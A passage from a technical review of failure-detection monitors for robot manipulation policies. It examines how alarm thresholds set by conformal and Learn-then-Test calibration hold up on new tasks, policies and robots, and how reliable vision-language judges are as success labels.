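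SAFE-MLP beats SAFE-LSTM on new tasks and new combinations. Compared with whichever SAFE monitor did better on each split, VLA-TUG is 2.1 points behind on new tasks, 0.8 ahead on new combinations and 8.9 ahead on new skills, so its advantage is clear only on new skills.

It is hard to say how much of that advantage comes from the labels. When both monitors were trained with whole-rollout labels, VLA-TUG scored 21.6% on new skills and SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1%. About half of the 17 points that VLA-TUG gained from its own labels therefore only brought it level with SAFE-LSTM. The two monitors also differ in their training loss, in how their settings were chosen and in whether the alarm threshold changes over time. VLA-TUG's two extra outputs don't seem to explain its lead, because its score on new skills rose to 43.6% without them.

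Results outside LIBERO-X were mixed. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, VLA-TUG led SAFE-LSTM by 47.9% to 34.9% with π0.5 but trailed by 47.4% to 51.2% with GR00T. On the real robot, VLA-TUG fell from 47.6% on seen tasks to 25.8% on unseen ones, and SAFE-LSTM fell from 44.5% to 25.1%. The 0.7-point gap on unseen tasks is much smaller than the standard deviations across the 40 runs, 12 points for VLA-TUG and 19 for SAFE-LSTM. The Euclidean monitor again did well on seen tasks, coming second with 45.1%, but came last on unseen ones with 8.3%.

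The low real-robot scores may partly reflect a shortage of data, since there were only 399 rollouts. The eight tasks also differed in how closely they resembled the others. A monitor tested on putting a mushroom on a plate had already trained on a similar task, putting a tomato in a bin, but none of the other seven tasks resembles flipping a basket upright. Separate scores for each task would show whether the monitors' scores dropped less on the mushroom task than on the basket task.

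## Does an alarm threshold set on known tasks hold on new ones?

ROC-AUC and early-detection area both summarise performance over many thresholds, but a robot at work needs a single one. Researchers usually set it by conformal calibration on successful rollouts of seen tasks, then apply it unchanged to unseen tasks, where it often fails to hold. Podolinsky and colleagues set thresholds meant to interrupt at most 15% of successful attempts, but on unseen tasks they interrupted an average of 26%.

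### From calibration scores to a threshold

The simplest version, max-conformal calibration, uses only the highest failure score from each successful rollout. Suppose engineers have 19 successful rollouts of the lid task and will accept false alarms on 10% of successful attempts. They sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest and work out which one to use:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

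*n* is the number of rollouts, and *α* is the accepted false-alarm rate. Since *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score.

This works because, if the next successful attempt is no different in kind from the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This is true however good or bad the monitor is. Random scores would also give 10% false alarms, but they would catch only about 10% of failures.

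Calling the new rollout "no different in kind" from the old ones assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping it with any of them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Another attempt at the lid task should satisfy this assumption if the policy and surroundings stay the same, but an attempt to close a drawer may not. The monitor might give every drawer attempt a higher score, and we couldn't tell that from the 19 lid scores.

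The rule also needs enough successful rollouts, because if *k* is larger than *n*, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. A 10% limit requires at least nine successes, a 5% limit 19 and a 2% limit 49. *VLA-FAIL* used 20 successes for a 5% limit, so by this rule the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. A single success with an unusually high score can then raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses many failures, which happened to some methods on some tasks.

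Even with exchangeability, the 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Their own threshold keeps the long-run rate at or below 10% only if at least two of their 19 rollouts belong to the highest-scoring tenth of all successes. The probability of that is

1 − 0.9¹⁹ − 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸ = 58%

If the rollouts come from several tasks, the rate is an average over those tasks too. A rate of 10% across ten equally common tasks could mean 2% on nine of them and 82% on the tenth.

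### A threshold that changes during the attempt

Like FAIL-Detect, *SAFE* uses a threshold that varies with time, so that it can be high at a delicate moment, such as when the gripper closes on the lid, and lower elsewhere. Xu and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. In the first group, calculate the mean score *μ*(*t*) at each step and a width *w*(*t*), which is the largest distance from the mean at that step once the most extreme rollouts are left out.
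3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest rise above the mean, measured in widths: *R* = maximum over *t* of (*s*(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)) / *w*(*t*).
4. Choose a number *h* that a share 1 − *α* of the *R* values don't exceed. The threshold at step *t* is *μ*(*t*) + *h* × *w*(*t*).

Suppose *h* is 1.5. At step 50, a mean of 0.20 and a width of 0.10 would give a threshold of 0.35. At step 150, a mean of 0.40 and a width of 0.20 would give a threshold of 0.70. A score of 0.50 would set off an alarm at step 50 but not at step 150.

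The third step reduces each rollout to one number so that the false-alarm limit applies to the whole rollout. If engineers instead allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each of 50 rounds, and the rounds were independent, 99.5% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one false alarm.

The varying threshold, like the constant one, relies on exchangeability, which a new task can break by changing the timing of the scores as well as their level. A harmless rise that normally comes at step 150 may set off an alarm if it comes at step 50 on the new task. *VLA-FAIL* avoids time-varying thresholds because attempts at some of its tasks vary in length, which is a related problem.

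### How a threshold can fail when the ranking doesn't

Suppose the highest scores of successful rollouts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of failed rollouts follow the same curve centred two units higher. A threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average for successful rollouts gives false alarms on 10% of them. The table shows what happens if a new task shifts both curves by one standard deviation.

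| Change in all scores | False alarms | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 | 1% | 39% | 69% | 92% |
| None | 10% | 76% | 83% | 92% |
| Up by 1 | 39% | 96% | 78% | 92% |

ROC-AUC never changes because the ranking of the scores stays the same. When the scores rise, false alarms almost quadruple, but balanced accuracy falls by only 5 points because the monitor also catches more failures. The downward shift is more dangerous and harder to notice. The monitor misses most failures while staying well within its false-alarm limit, so the threshold would pass a test that checked only false alarms.

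Gu and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on seen tasks, then measured the share of successful rollouts on unseen tasks that triggered no alarm. This share should be close to 1 − *α*. It was close with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and in SimplerEnv, but too low with π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and on the real Franka arm. None of the competing monitors stayed near the target on all five benchmarks either. The published curves come from a single split of the tasks, so another split could change which benchmarks are near the target.

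The π0 result resembles the table's last row. With π0, SAFE-MLP had almost the same average ROC-AUC on seen and unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, yet the threshold produced more false alarms than intended. Gu and colleagues still favour conformal calibration as a principled way to choose a threshold. They also point out that their monitors miss fewer failures than the others, which matters more than false alarms where safety is critical. But a threshold that is too low for a new task catches more failures regardless of the monitor's quality, so the comparison should include false-alarm rates.

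Park and colleagues also set their thresholds from successful rollouts of seen tasks, with one threshold for testing on seen tasks and another for testing on unseen ones. The two thresholds come from different data, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of a new task. In simulation, the threshold for seen tasks comes from the successes among 35 rollouts, and the one for unseen tasks comes from the successes among 105. On the real arm, the successes come from 12 and 36 rollouts. The larger sets should give steadier thresholds, which could hide part of the drop in performance on unseen tasks.

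Ma and colleagues rely on exchangeability even more heavily, because they use successes from three tasks to set a threshold for seven others. They plot balanced accuracy on those seven tasks, but balanced accuracy can stay fairly high while false alarms multiply.

### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

Conformal calibration on successes alone does not limit the rate of missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore calibrate VLA-TUG with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method that can enforce several limits at once. They set a maximum false-alarm rate *α* and a minimum early-detection rate *β*. This requires a calibration set with both successes and failed rollouts with labelled failure onsets. In the LIBERO-X tests, the set contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

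The method tries 181 possible thresholds. For each one, it counts the false alarms and missed early detections in the calibration set, then calculates how likely counts this low would be if the true rates violated the limits. It accepts a threshold only if this probability is at most 0.25% for both limits. The cutoff is 0.25% because the search starts from 40 different places and the chance of a mistake anywhere must stay below 10% (40 × 0.25%). The method then picks the accepted threshold with the most early detections. If it accepts none, it abstains and returns no threshold.

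With 80 calibration successes and a false-alarm limit of 25%, for example, the method accepts a threshold only if it causes at most nine false alarms (11%). This safety margin makes the guarantee stronger than the conformal one, which holds only on average. If new rollouts are exchangeable with the old ones, the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of meeting both limits.

### Does Learn-then-Test hold up better on new tasks?

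Podolinsky and colleagues tested whether an alarm threshold set on known tasks holds on unseen ones, using 14 runs that withheld new tasks, combinations or skills. For false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed within the limit in 40 to 86% of the runs where Learn-then-Test returned a threshold. With max-conformal calibration, it stayed within the limit in at most 21% of runs.

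The comparison favours Learn-then-Test, partly because the percentages leave out the runs in which it abstained, which were four to seven of the 14. If abstentions count as failures, its share drops to between 29% and 43%. That is still higher than max-conformal's share, but this count is somewhat unfair to Learn-then-Test, since giving no threshold is better than giving a bad one. A direct comparison would score max-conformal only on the runs in which Learn-then-Test returned a threshold, but the published results don't include that.

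The number of abstentions also depends on how Podolinsky and colleagues chose the early-detection limits. For each false-alarm limit, they used the highest early-detection limit that the method could certify in at least half of the runs. These limits are modest. For example, the early-detection limit was 35% when the false-alarm limit was 20%. With a 10% false-alarm limit, Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in any run, while max-conformal's threshold held on unseen tasks in half of the runs.

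Counting the runs that meet a limit also judges max-conformal by a standard it isn't designed to meet. On seen tasks, its limit held in 57 to 71% of runs, roughly what the 58% calculation above suggests, and its average false-alarm rates were at or very near their targets. It failed on unseen tasks, where the false-alarm rate was 37% instead of the intended 20%, and 57% instead of the intended 30%.

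The next table pairs settings of the two methods that gave similar false-alarm rates on seen tasks.

| Method and false-alarm limit | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen | Unseen runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% | 7 of 14 |
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% | 5 of 7 |
| Max-conformal, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 50.7% | 2 of 14 |
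| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% | 6 of 7 |
| Max-conformal, 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 77.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Learn-then-Test, 50% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 77.6% | 4 of 10 |

Within each pair, the thresholds behave almost identically on unseen tasks. Learn-then-Test meets its limit more often mainly because it is calibrated to stay well below that limit, and an engineer could get much the same effect by giving max-conformal a stricter limit. The match is approximate because the Learn-then-Test rows leave out the runs where it abstained. The 14 runs also contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks, so the counts show a trend rather than precise rates.

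Learn-then-Test remains useful. On seen tasks, both limits held in every run where it returned a threshold, and when it abstains, engineers learn that their monitor or data can't support the rates they want. But whether it abstains depends only on rollouts of seen tasks, so engineers can't use it to detect that a particular new task is unlike the old ones. Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three calibration methods they compared has a formal guarantee on unseen tasks.

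### What an alarm means on a new task

Suppose a robot fails on 30% of its attempts, and its monitor catches 60% of the failures and raises false alarms on 15% of the successes. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor will raise 180 genuine alarms and 105 false ones, so 63% of its alarms will be genuine. If a new task raises the false-alarm rate to 39% and the other rates stay the same, the monitor will raise 273 false alarms, and only 40% of its alarms will be genuine.

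That assumes the monitor still catches 60% of failures. If success and failure scores follow bell curves of equal width and rise by the same amount, it will catch 84%, and 48% of alarms will be genuine. A higher failure rate on the new task can hide the fact that the monitor is interrupting a far larger share of successful attempts. If the robot fails on 60% of attempts, 70% of alarms will be genuine even if the monitor still catches only 60% of failures and raises false alarms on 39% of successful attempts.

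Because Learn-then-Test limits both kinds of error, Podolinsky and colleagues can put the two limits into Bayes' rule to get a minimum share of genuine alarms. With *p* again the share of attempts that fail, the minimum is

*pβ* / (*pβ* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

The guaranteed minimum ranged from 58% to 71% across the settings. The lowest figure comes from limits of 15% for both early detection and false alarms. When *α* and *β* are equal, the formula reduces to *p*, so this minimum is no better than random alarms would achieve. The highest figure comes from limits of 35% for early detection and 20% for false alarms, and it depends on the robot failing in more than half of its attempts. With the same limits and a robot that fails 30% of the time, the minimum would be 43%.

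On unseen tasks, the minimum held in 70 to 100% of the runs with a threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to different failure rates on the calibration and new tasks, and suggest updating *p* with a moving average as the robot works. This would help only partly. Using the unseen tasks' actual failure rate raised the share of runs where the minimum held from 80% to 100% at the 40% false-alarm limit, but lowered it from 70% to 60% at the 50% limit.

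### Thresholds that adapt

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with adaptive thresholds. The monitor reads the output of a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. The threshold is adaptive only in that it changes during an attempt, as in *SAFE*. Its values are set in advance from successful calibration rollouts, so nothing that happens on a new task changes them. Zhang and colleagues also split their rollouts at random rather than by task, so their results don't show how well the threshold would work on a withheld task.

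Their results do show that a threshold can fail even without new tasks. On four long simulated tasks, FAIL-Detect had a ROC-AUC of 71%, but its calibrated threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. On household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, the simplest version of their own monitor had a ROC-AUC of 73% and a balanced accuracy of 56%. Timing may be part of the reason, because the same step number can come near the end of one task and early in another. Successful attempts took an average of 2,375 steps to turn on a radio and 13,657 to set out mousetraps.

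Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm limit that gave the best balanced accuracy, which was 2% for their main monitor on two of the three simulated benchmarks. Choosing a limit this way requires labelled failures, which nobody has for a new task. The 2% is also not a real guarantee, because that would require 49 successes in the calibration set. Judging by how they split their data, the set for the four long tasks would contain only about ten.

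*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), which studies monitors for models that keep learning during use, lists several statistical methods for cases where exchangeability fails. One, by Gibbs and Candès, adjusts the false-alarm setting as results come in. A simple version for robots would raise the threshold by 0.09 after each false alarm and lower it by 0.01 after each successful run without an alarm. On any task, the threshold would stop drifting once 10% of successful runs set off alarms.

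Xu et al. and Podolinsky et al. both propose adapting thresholds during use as future work. This is difficult because an alarm normally stops the attempt, so nobody learns whether the robot would have succeeded. Engineers would have to let some attempts continue after an alarm, which is reasonable if the robot might drop a sponge but not if it might spill a pan of hot oil.

Other methods give more weight to calibration rollouts that resemble the new task, but this can't help if none do. Another approach tolerates a limited departure from exchangeability, but it requires a limit on how much the scores of successes can change. If the chance of a success landing in any given range of scores changes by at most *d*, the false-alarm rate rises by at most *d*. For the upward shift in the bell-curve example, *d* is 38%, so the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 48%. Engineers can't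 know *d* before the robot has tried the new task. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead uses contrast sets, which are deliberate variations on familiar situations, in both training and calibration.

### Recalibrating on the new task

The most direct remedy is to collect successful rollouts of the new task and set the threshold again. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate the threshold in less than two milliseconds, so nearly all the work is in collecting the rollouts.

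Xu and colleagues recalibrated thresholds for changed set-ups rather than new tasks, using 17 successes with a crumpled towel in the folding task and 20 with an unfamiliar green towel in the cleaning task. Most monitors did worse with thresholds from the familiar set-up than with the recalibrated ones. The comparison is rough because they tested the recalibrated thresholds on 20 rollouts and most of the familiar ones on 50. In the changed set-ups, only 13 or 14 successes determined the final height of the threshold, enough to support a false-alarm limit of about 7% but not the intended 5%.

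Successes are also hardest to collect on tasks where the robot often fails, which is where a monitor is most needed. A robot that succeeds on 30% of its attempts needs about 63 attempts to produce 19 successes, and someone has to supervise and label every attempt. At 4.25%, the best success rate of any specialised policy on RoboDojo's Open tasks, it would need almost 450. With that many labelled rollouts, engineers could also retrain the monitor on the task, which would then no longer be unseen.

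A new threshold also can't make up for scores that separate failures from successes less well on new tasks. VLA-TUG gave early warning of 65% of failures on seen LIBERO-X tasks but only 35% on unseen ones, with similar false alarm rates (14% and 16% of successes, respectively).

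## Do monitors survive a change of surroundings, policy or robot?

A robot that puts a lid on a pot may later do the same task under conditions its monitor wasn't trained on, such as dimmer light, a newer policy or a different arm. With a new policy, monitors that use camera images or movements have sometimes kept all of their accuracy and sometimes dropped almost to chance, while monitors that use internal features have mostly stopped working. Much less is known about new robots, because the available tests of detection also change several other things.

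### Which monitors can still run

New surroundings don't change the policy, so any monitor can still run, though it may not work well. A new policy is a bigger obstacle. A monitor of internal features takes a list of numbers of a fixed length, and another policy may produce a longer or shorter list. Even if the lengths match, the numbers may not mean the same thing. For example, the 12th number might rise in one policy when the gripper closes on nothing, and in another when a drawer opens.

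| What the monitor reads | New surroundings | New policy | New robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | Runs | Runs only if the features have the same length | Runs only if the features have the same length |
| Overlap between successive plans | Runs | Runs if the plans overlap | Runs, but the scores may change in scale |
| Camera images | Runs | Runs | Runs, but the arm looks different |
| Camera images and planned actions | Runs | Runs if the actions have the same format | Often needs retraining |

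The last row includes Foresight, the world-model monitor from Zhang and colleagues. An action has 7 numbers on LIBERO but 23 on their simulated household robot, so they train a new predictor for each dataset.

### Clutter, lighting and wording

*SAFECAST* tests a feature-based monitor from *SAFE* in changed surroundings, then tries to improve it with contrast sets. In simulation, the researchers added irrelevant objects to LIBERO-Spatial scenes or had ChatGPT reword the instructions, then reran the policy. On a real Franka arm, they also changed the background, introduced new objects and combined visual changes with new wording.

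The simulation test used 2,406 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that disturbs LIBERO tasks in many ways. The real-world test included clutter, different lighting, new objects and altered starting positions. It also had some new tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of surroundings alone.

The table gives F1 scores in per cent for thresholds with a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%. F1 combines precision *P* and the true-positive rate *T*:

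F1 = 2*PT* / (*P* + *T*)

| Policy and test | Alarm on every rollout | No contrast sets | In training only | In calibration only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 52.7 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 83.1 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| π0, Franka | 73.2 | 16.9 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 76.5 | 62.7 | 77.0 | 62.1 | 68.6 |

Using contrast sets in training helped in all four tests. Using them in calibration alone clearly helped only π0 in simulation. On the Franka, adding them to calibration as well as training lowered the score, probably because successes in disturbed scenes had higher failure scores, which raised the threshold.

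The real-robot results are poor in absolute terms. An F1 of 16.9% means the original monitor caught only about one π0 failure in ten, unless most of its alarms were false. Even the best version for π0 scored far below a monitor that raises an alarm on every rollout. That comparison is a little harsh, since constant alarms earn a high F1 when most attempts fail, but it shows that the monitor would be of little practical use at this setting.

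The researchers don't report the monitor's score on undisturbed rollouts or break the test scores down by type of disturbance, so we can't tell how much each disturbance lowered accuracy or how much of the loss the contrast sets recovered. Some of the improvement may come simply from having more failures to learn from. For π0 in simulation, the original training set had 16 failed rollouts and the contrast sets added 15. A fairer comparison would add the same number of undisturbed failures instead.

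*SAFECAST* also reports gains of 12 to 21 points in ROC-AUC, averaged over nine threshold settings. This ROC-AUC covers only the part of the curve that those settings reach, whereas the usual one covers the whole curve. A monitor that always raises an alarm therefore scores 0, and a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance.

More variety in training did not reliably help. The researchers tried three kinds of lighting, three tabletop textures, passive instructions and phrases such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Training on all of these together generally worked worse than training on irrelevant objects and simple paraphrases. The main exception was ROC-AUC with π0, which improved.

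Agia's box-closing test, by contrast, compared familiar objects with unfamiliar ones, and the change disrupted the image-based monitors far more than STAC. A change in camera position also deserves its own test. *RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark of robot-arm videos with the failures marked, has separate tests for new tasks and new camera views.

### A new policy on the same robot

Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on rollouts from one policy and tested it on rollouts from another. Their real-robot tests used a small ReactorX arm and three policies: π0.5, a smaller VLA called SmolVLA, and ACT, a compact policy that learns from demonstrations. The right-hand column shows Foresight's results when they trained and tested it on the same policy.

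| Training policy | Test policy | ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC without a change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 94% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 92% | 93% |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 67% | 79% |
| ACT | π0.5 | 56% | 87% |

A monitor trained on π0.5 scored no lower when tested on ACT, but one trained on ACT scored 31 points lower when tested on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes more often. If it misses a toy lion, it may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. ACT tends to fail after the same miss, so a monitor trained only on ACT may classify the start of a recovery as a failure.

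This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the monitor trained on π0.5 did so much worse on SmolVLA than on ACT. The mix of tasks may have affected the scores. SmolVLA succeeded on 65% of attempts at arranging objects in a basket and on about 30% at the other two tasks. A monitor that only recognised the arranging task, and gave it a lower failure score, would have a ROC-AUC of 67% on those rollouts, the same as Foresight. On ACT's rollouts, a monitor that only recognised the task ACT nearly always failed would have a ROC-AUC of about 70%, so Foresight's 94% there must reflect more than task recognition.

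In simulation, Foresight had a ROC-AUC of 64% and a balanced accuracy of 90% when transferred from π0-FAST to OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. With a ROC-AUC of 64%, a constant threshold could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 82%. Foresight's threshold changes over time, so the extra accuracy may come partly from failed LIBERO rollouts lasting longer than successful ones.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor that doesn't read the policy's internal features. One part checks the current camera images for signs of failure, and the other predicts what the planned actions will lead to. A change of policy therefore needn't stop the monitor from running. But in the main tests, including those on a real robot, the researchers trained it on rollouts from the same policy it then monitored, so those results don't measure transfer to a new policy.

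### Signals that might carry over

Yang and colleagues designed Tri-Info to work across policies. Instead of learning where failures lie in one policy's feature space, it measures statistical relationships between the robot's actions and its observations. The measurements rest on two quantities from information theory. Entropy, *H*, measures how uncertain or spread out something is:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

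Mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Suppose a gripper moves left and right equally often, so each move has an entropy of 1 bit. If it always alternates, each move determines the next, and the mutual information between successive moves is also 1 bit, whereas if the moves are independent, it is zero.

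Tri-Info estimates three such quantities over the latest 30 steps, where *A*ₜ stands for the action at step *t* and *S*ₜ for the state:

| Signal | What it measures | What happens in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| *H*(*A*ₜ) | Spread of actions | Falls when the robot freezes, rises when it moves erratically |
| *I*(*A*ₜ; *A*ₜ₊₁) | Dependence between successive actions | Falls when movements lose their continuity |
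| *I*(*S*ₜ, *S*ₜ₊₁; *A*ₜ) | Dependence between actions and changes in the state | Falls when the robot acts as if it held an object it had missed |

A small recurrent network turns each signal into a probability of failure, and the monitor averages the three.

Mutual information is attractive for a new policy because it doesn't depend on how the policy encodes its actions. Reordering the numbers or doubling them all leaves it unchanged. Entropy is less robust when actions are continuous, because doubling seven numbers adds 7 bits. The results partly fit this. Used alone, the entropy signal had the highest balanced accuracy of the three on familiar policies (87%) and the lowest after a transfer (60%). Accuracy fell only from 84% to 77% for the signal that measures dependence between successive actions. The third signal should also be robust, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 67%, perhaps because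 30 steps are too few to estimate a relationship among so many numbers.

### Where Tri-Info carries over

The next table compares Tri-Info with a *SAFE* monitor in three transfers. ALOHA is a real robot arm. Balanced accuracy is an average over ten points in the rollout, so it may not match ROC-AUC closely.

| Training | Test | Tri-Info, ROC-AUC | Tri-Info, balanced accuracy | *SAFE*, balanced accuracy |
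|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 82% | 90% | 50% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, block into a cup, ALOHA | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | ACT, cup onto a plate, ALOHA | 89% | 82% | Cannot run |

Only the first transfer changes the policy and nothing else. π0 and π0.5 are closely related models from the same company, yet the *SAFE* monitor fell to chance. On familiar policies, Tri-Info scored 83% and *SAFE* 82%, so a test without a change of policy would have given no reason to prefer Tri-Info.

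A milder change is to fine-tune the same policy on different demonstrations. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 once on expert demonstrations and once on a mixture that included clumsy ones. Tri-Info's balanced accuracy on the second version was 73% when they trained it on that version and 72% when they trained it on the first. A company that updates its policy might therefore not need a new monitor each time, though this test covered only one task.

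The two ALOHA transfers move from simulation to reality and also change the task, the scene and the robot. The results are encouraging because so much changed, but for the same reason they can't show which change caused the errors. They also cover only 60 rollouts of the block task and 120 of the cup task. At 60% of the way through the block rollouts, balanced accuracy was 71%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 79%.

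### Does it work without retraining?

Tri-Info transfers without retraining on labelled data, as Yang and colleagues say, but part of the system needs unlabelled data from the new policy or robot. Before estimating the three signals, Tri-Info compresses the policy's long feature lists to seven numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to shorten its input and then reconstruct it. The researchers train a new autoencoder for each combination of policy and dataset, using unlabelled rollouts that include the test rollouts. The failure-scoring networks and the alarm threshold stay the same.

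Someone installing Tri-Info on a new robot would therefore have to record some attempts before the monitor could work. These attempts would not need labels, but the robot would be unmonitored while they were recorded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using the test rollouts gives the compression model some advance access to the test data, and that a separate set of unlabelled rollouts would avoid this.

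Tri-Info also has a version that needs neither the compression model nor access to the policy's internals, only the commands sent to the robot and its joint positions. Its balanced accuracy was 86% in the transfer from π0 to π0.5 and 73% in the transfer to ACT on ALOHA, compared with 91% and 82% for the full system in the same experiment. The 86% and 73% figures are better estimates of how well Tri-Info works with no preparation on the new robot, but they don't include the block task, on which the full system did worst.

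Compression accounts for part of the success. When the researchers gave the *SAFE* monitor compressed features, its balanced accuracy in the transfer from π0 to π0.5 rose from 50% to 81%. On the block task, its ROC-AUC rose from 61% to 86%, higher than Tri-Info's, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. The monitor ranked the real rollouts well, but all its scores had shifted, so the threshold set in simulation no longer worked. A few labelled successes on the real arm might have fixed much of this.

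*SAFECAST* trained a monitor on simulated rollouts and set its threshold on real ones. Averaged over the threshold settings, the monitor's F1 on the Franka was 52%, compared with 48% for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real rollouts. Simulation can evidently supply useful training data, but both scores are well below the 73% for a monitor that always raises an alarm.

### A different robot

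*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to detect and correct mistakes. The training data came from disturbing a simulated Franka Panda arm as it picked up, pushed and stacked cubes. Every ten steps, the model checks for a failure and, if it finds one, moves the gripper itself before returning control to the policy.

They then used the model, without further training, on a simulated xArm 6. The policy's success rate at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%. The policy already succeeded on every attempt at the other two tasks, and still did with the model. The robot was new only to the model, because the researchers had fine-tuned the policy on 1,000 xArm demonstrations of each task. They appear to have made about 25 attempts per task, so the improvement is roughly five more successes and could be partly luck.

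This result measures how often the robot succeeds with help, not how accurately the model detects failures. The two can differ because a false alarm can be harmless if the correction is small, and may even free an arm that is about to get stuck, while a correct alarm can be useless if the correction is wrong. Lin and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 91% on new simulated arrangements of the objects, but they give no separate figure for the xArm. For comparison, a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 76%, since one that always answered "no failure" scored 24%.

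*Guardian* (2025) has the same limitation, because its robot test also measures how often the arm completes its tasks. The paper describes a vision-language model that checks the work of a real UR5 arm without any training on that robot, and lets the arm retry after a failure.

Foresight had a ROC-AUC of 89% on 44 rollouts of a single task on a Franka arm, after Zhang and colleagues had trained both its predictor and its failure detector on Franka data. They describe this test as evidence that Foresight generalises across robots, but it shows only that the same design can work on a second robot once someone has collected and labelled rollouts on it. Tri-Info's ALOHA results come closer to a test of one monitor on two robots. To isolate the effect of the robot, researchers would need to run the same policy on two arms, with the same tasks and scene, and train the monitor on data from only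 one of them.

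## Do vision-language judges transfer better across robots and datasets?

A vision-language judge needs only a recording and an instruction, so it can still run when the policy or robot is new, whereas a monitor that reads a policy's internal features might not. It may also handle a new task without retraining. An engineer can ask whether the lid is on the pot, and a model trained on huge numbers of images and captions can probably recognize lids and pots. The judge's task is also easier than a monitor's, because it assesses a finished attempt instead of predicting how one will end.

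The best judge in a test on 14 collections of robot recordings was wrong about one attempt in four. The judges built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

### What researchers use the verdicts for

A judge's verdict can serve as a reward for training a policy, a filter that selects successful attempts for training, a label for comparing policies, or a signal to retry. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that researchers usually treat the verdict as ground truth and rarely test the judge thoroughly first.

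Even an imperfect judge can provide useful rewards. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to score finished attempts from 1 to 5, then used its scores to teach a WidowX arm two new tasks by trial and error. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at placing a toy monkey on a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, it reached 75% and 90%. With scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, it reached 10% on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

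A poor judge may do harm when it decides whether a robot retries a step. In *Guardian*, a UR5 arm succeeded on 34 of 60 attempts with no judge, 28 with an untuned vision-language model checking each step, and 44 with the same model after training on robot failures. When people moved or swapped objects during the attempts, the totals were 9, 25 and 38, respectively. The drop from 34 to 28 could be luck, but false alarms could also cause it by making the robot redo steps that went well.

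Errors also shrink the measured difference between two policies. Suppose a policy succeeds on a share *p* of attempts, and the judge accepts a share *S* of successes and rejects a share *R* of failures. The success rate it reports is

*pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) = (1 − *R*) + *p*(*S* + *R* − 1)

*S* + *R* is twice the balanced accuracy. With a balanced accuracy of 77%, *S* + *R* − 1 is 0.54, so a true 20-point lead for one policy looks like about 11 points. At 60%, it looks like 4. These figures assume that the judge has the same error rates for both policies. If it is more lenient towards one of them, it can even rank the worse policy higher.

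Using a judge to filter training data has a similar problem. If a robot succeeds on 40 of 100 attempts, a judge that accepts 85% of successes and rejects 69% of failures will keep 34 successes and about 19 failures, so more than a third of the filtered data will be failures.

### Fourteen sources and one question

Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, 12 from real robots and two from simulators. They drew 2,197 attempts from these, 1,176 failed and 1,021 successful, and used the outcome labels that came with them. They inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

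Many failure benchmarks rely on staged failures, such as a person dropping an object on purpose or a recording of a success paired with a different instruction. A judge can then score well by learning to recognise the staging. In eight of FailBench's sources, the failures occurred naturally during attempts. The abstract says 75% of the failures occurred naturally, but the share is 72% according to the published counts. The 75% is the share of all attempts, successful or not, that come from those eight sources.

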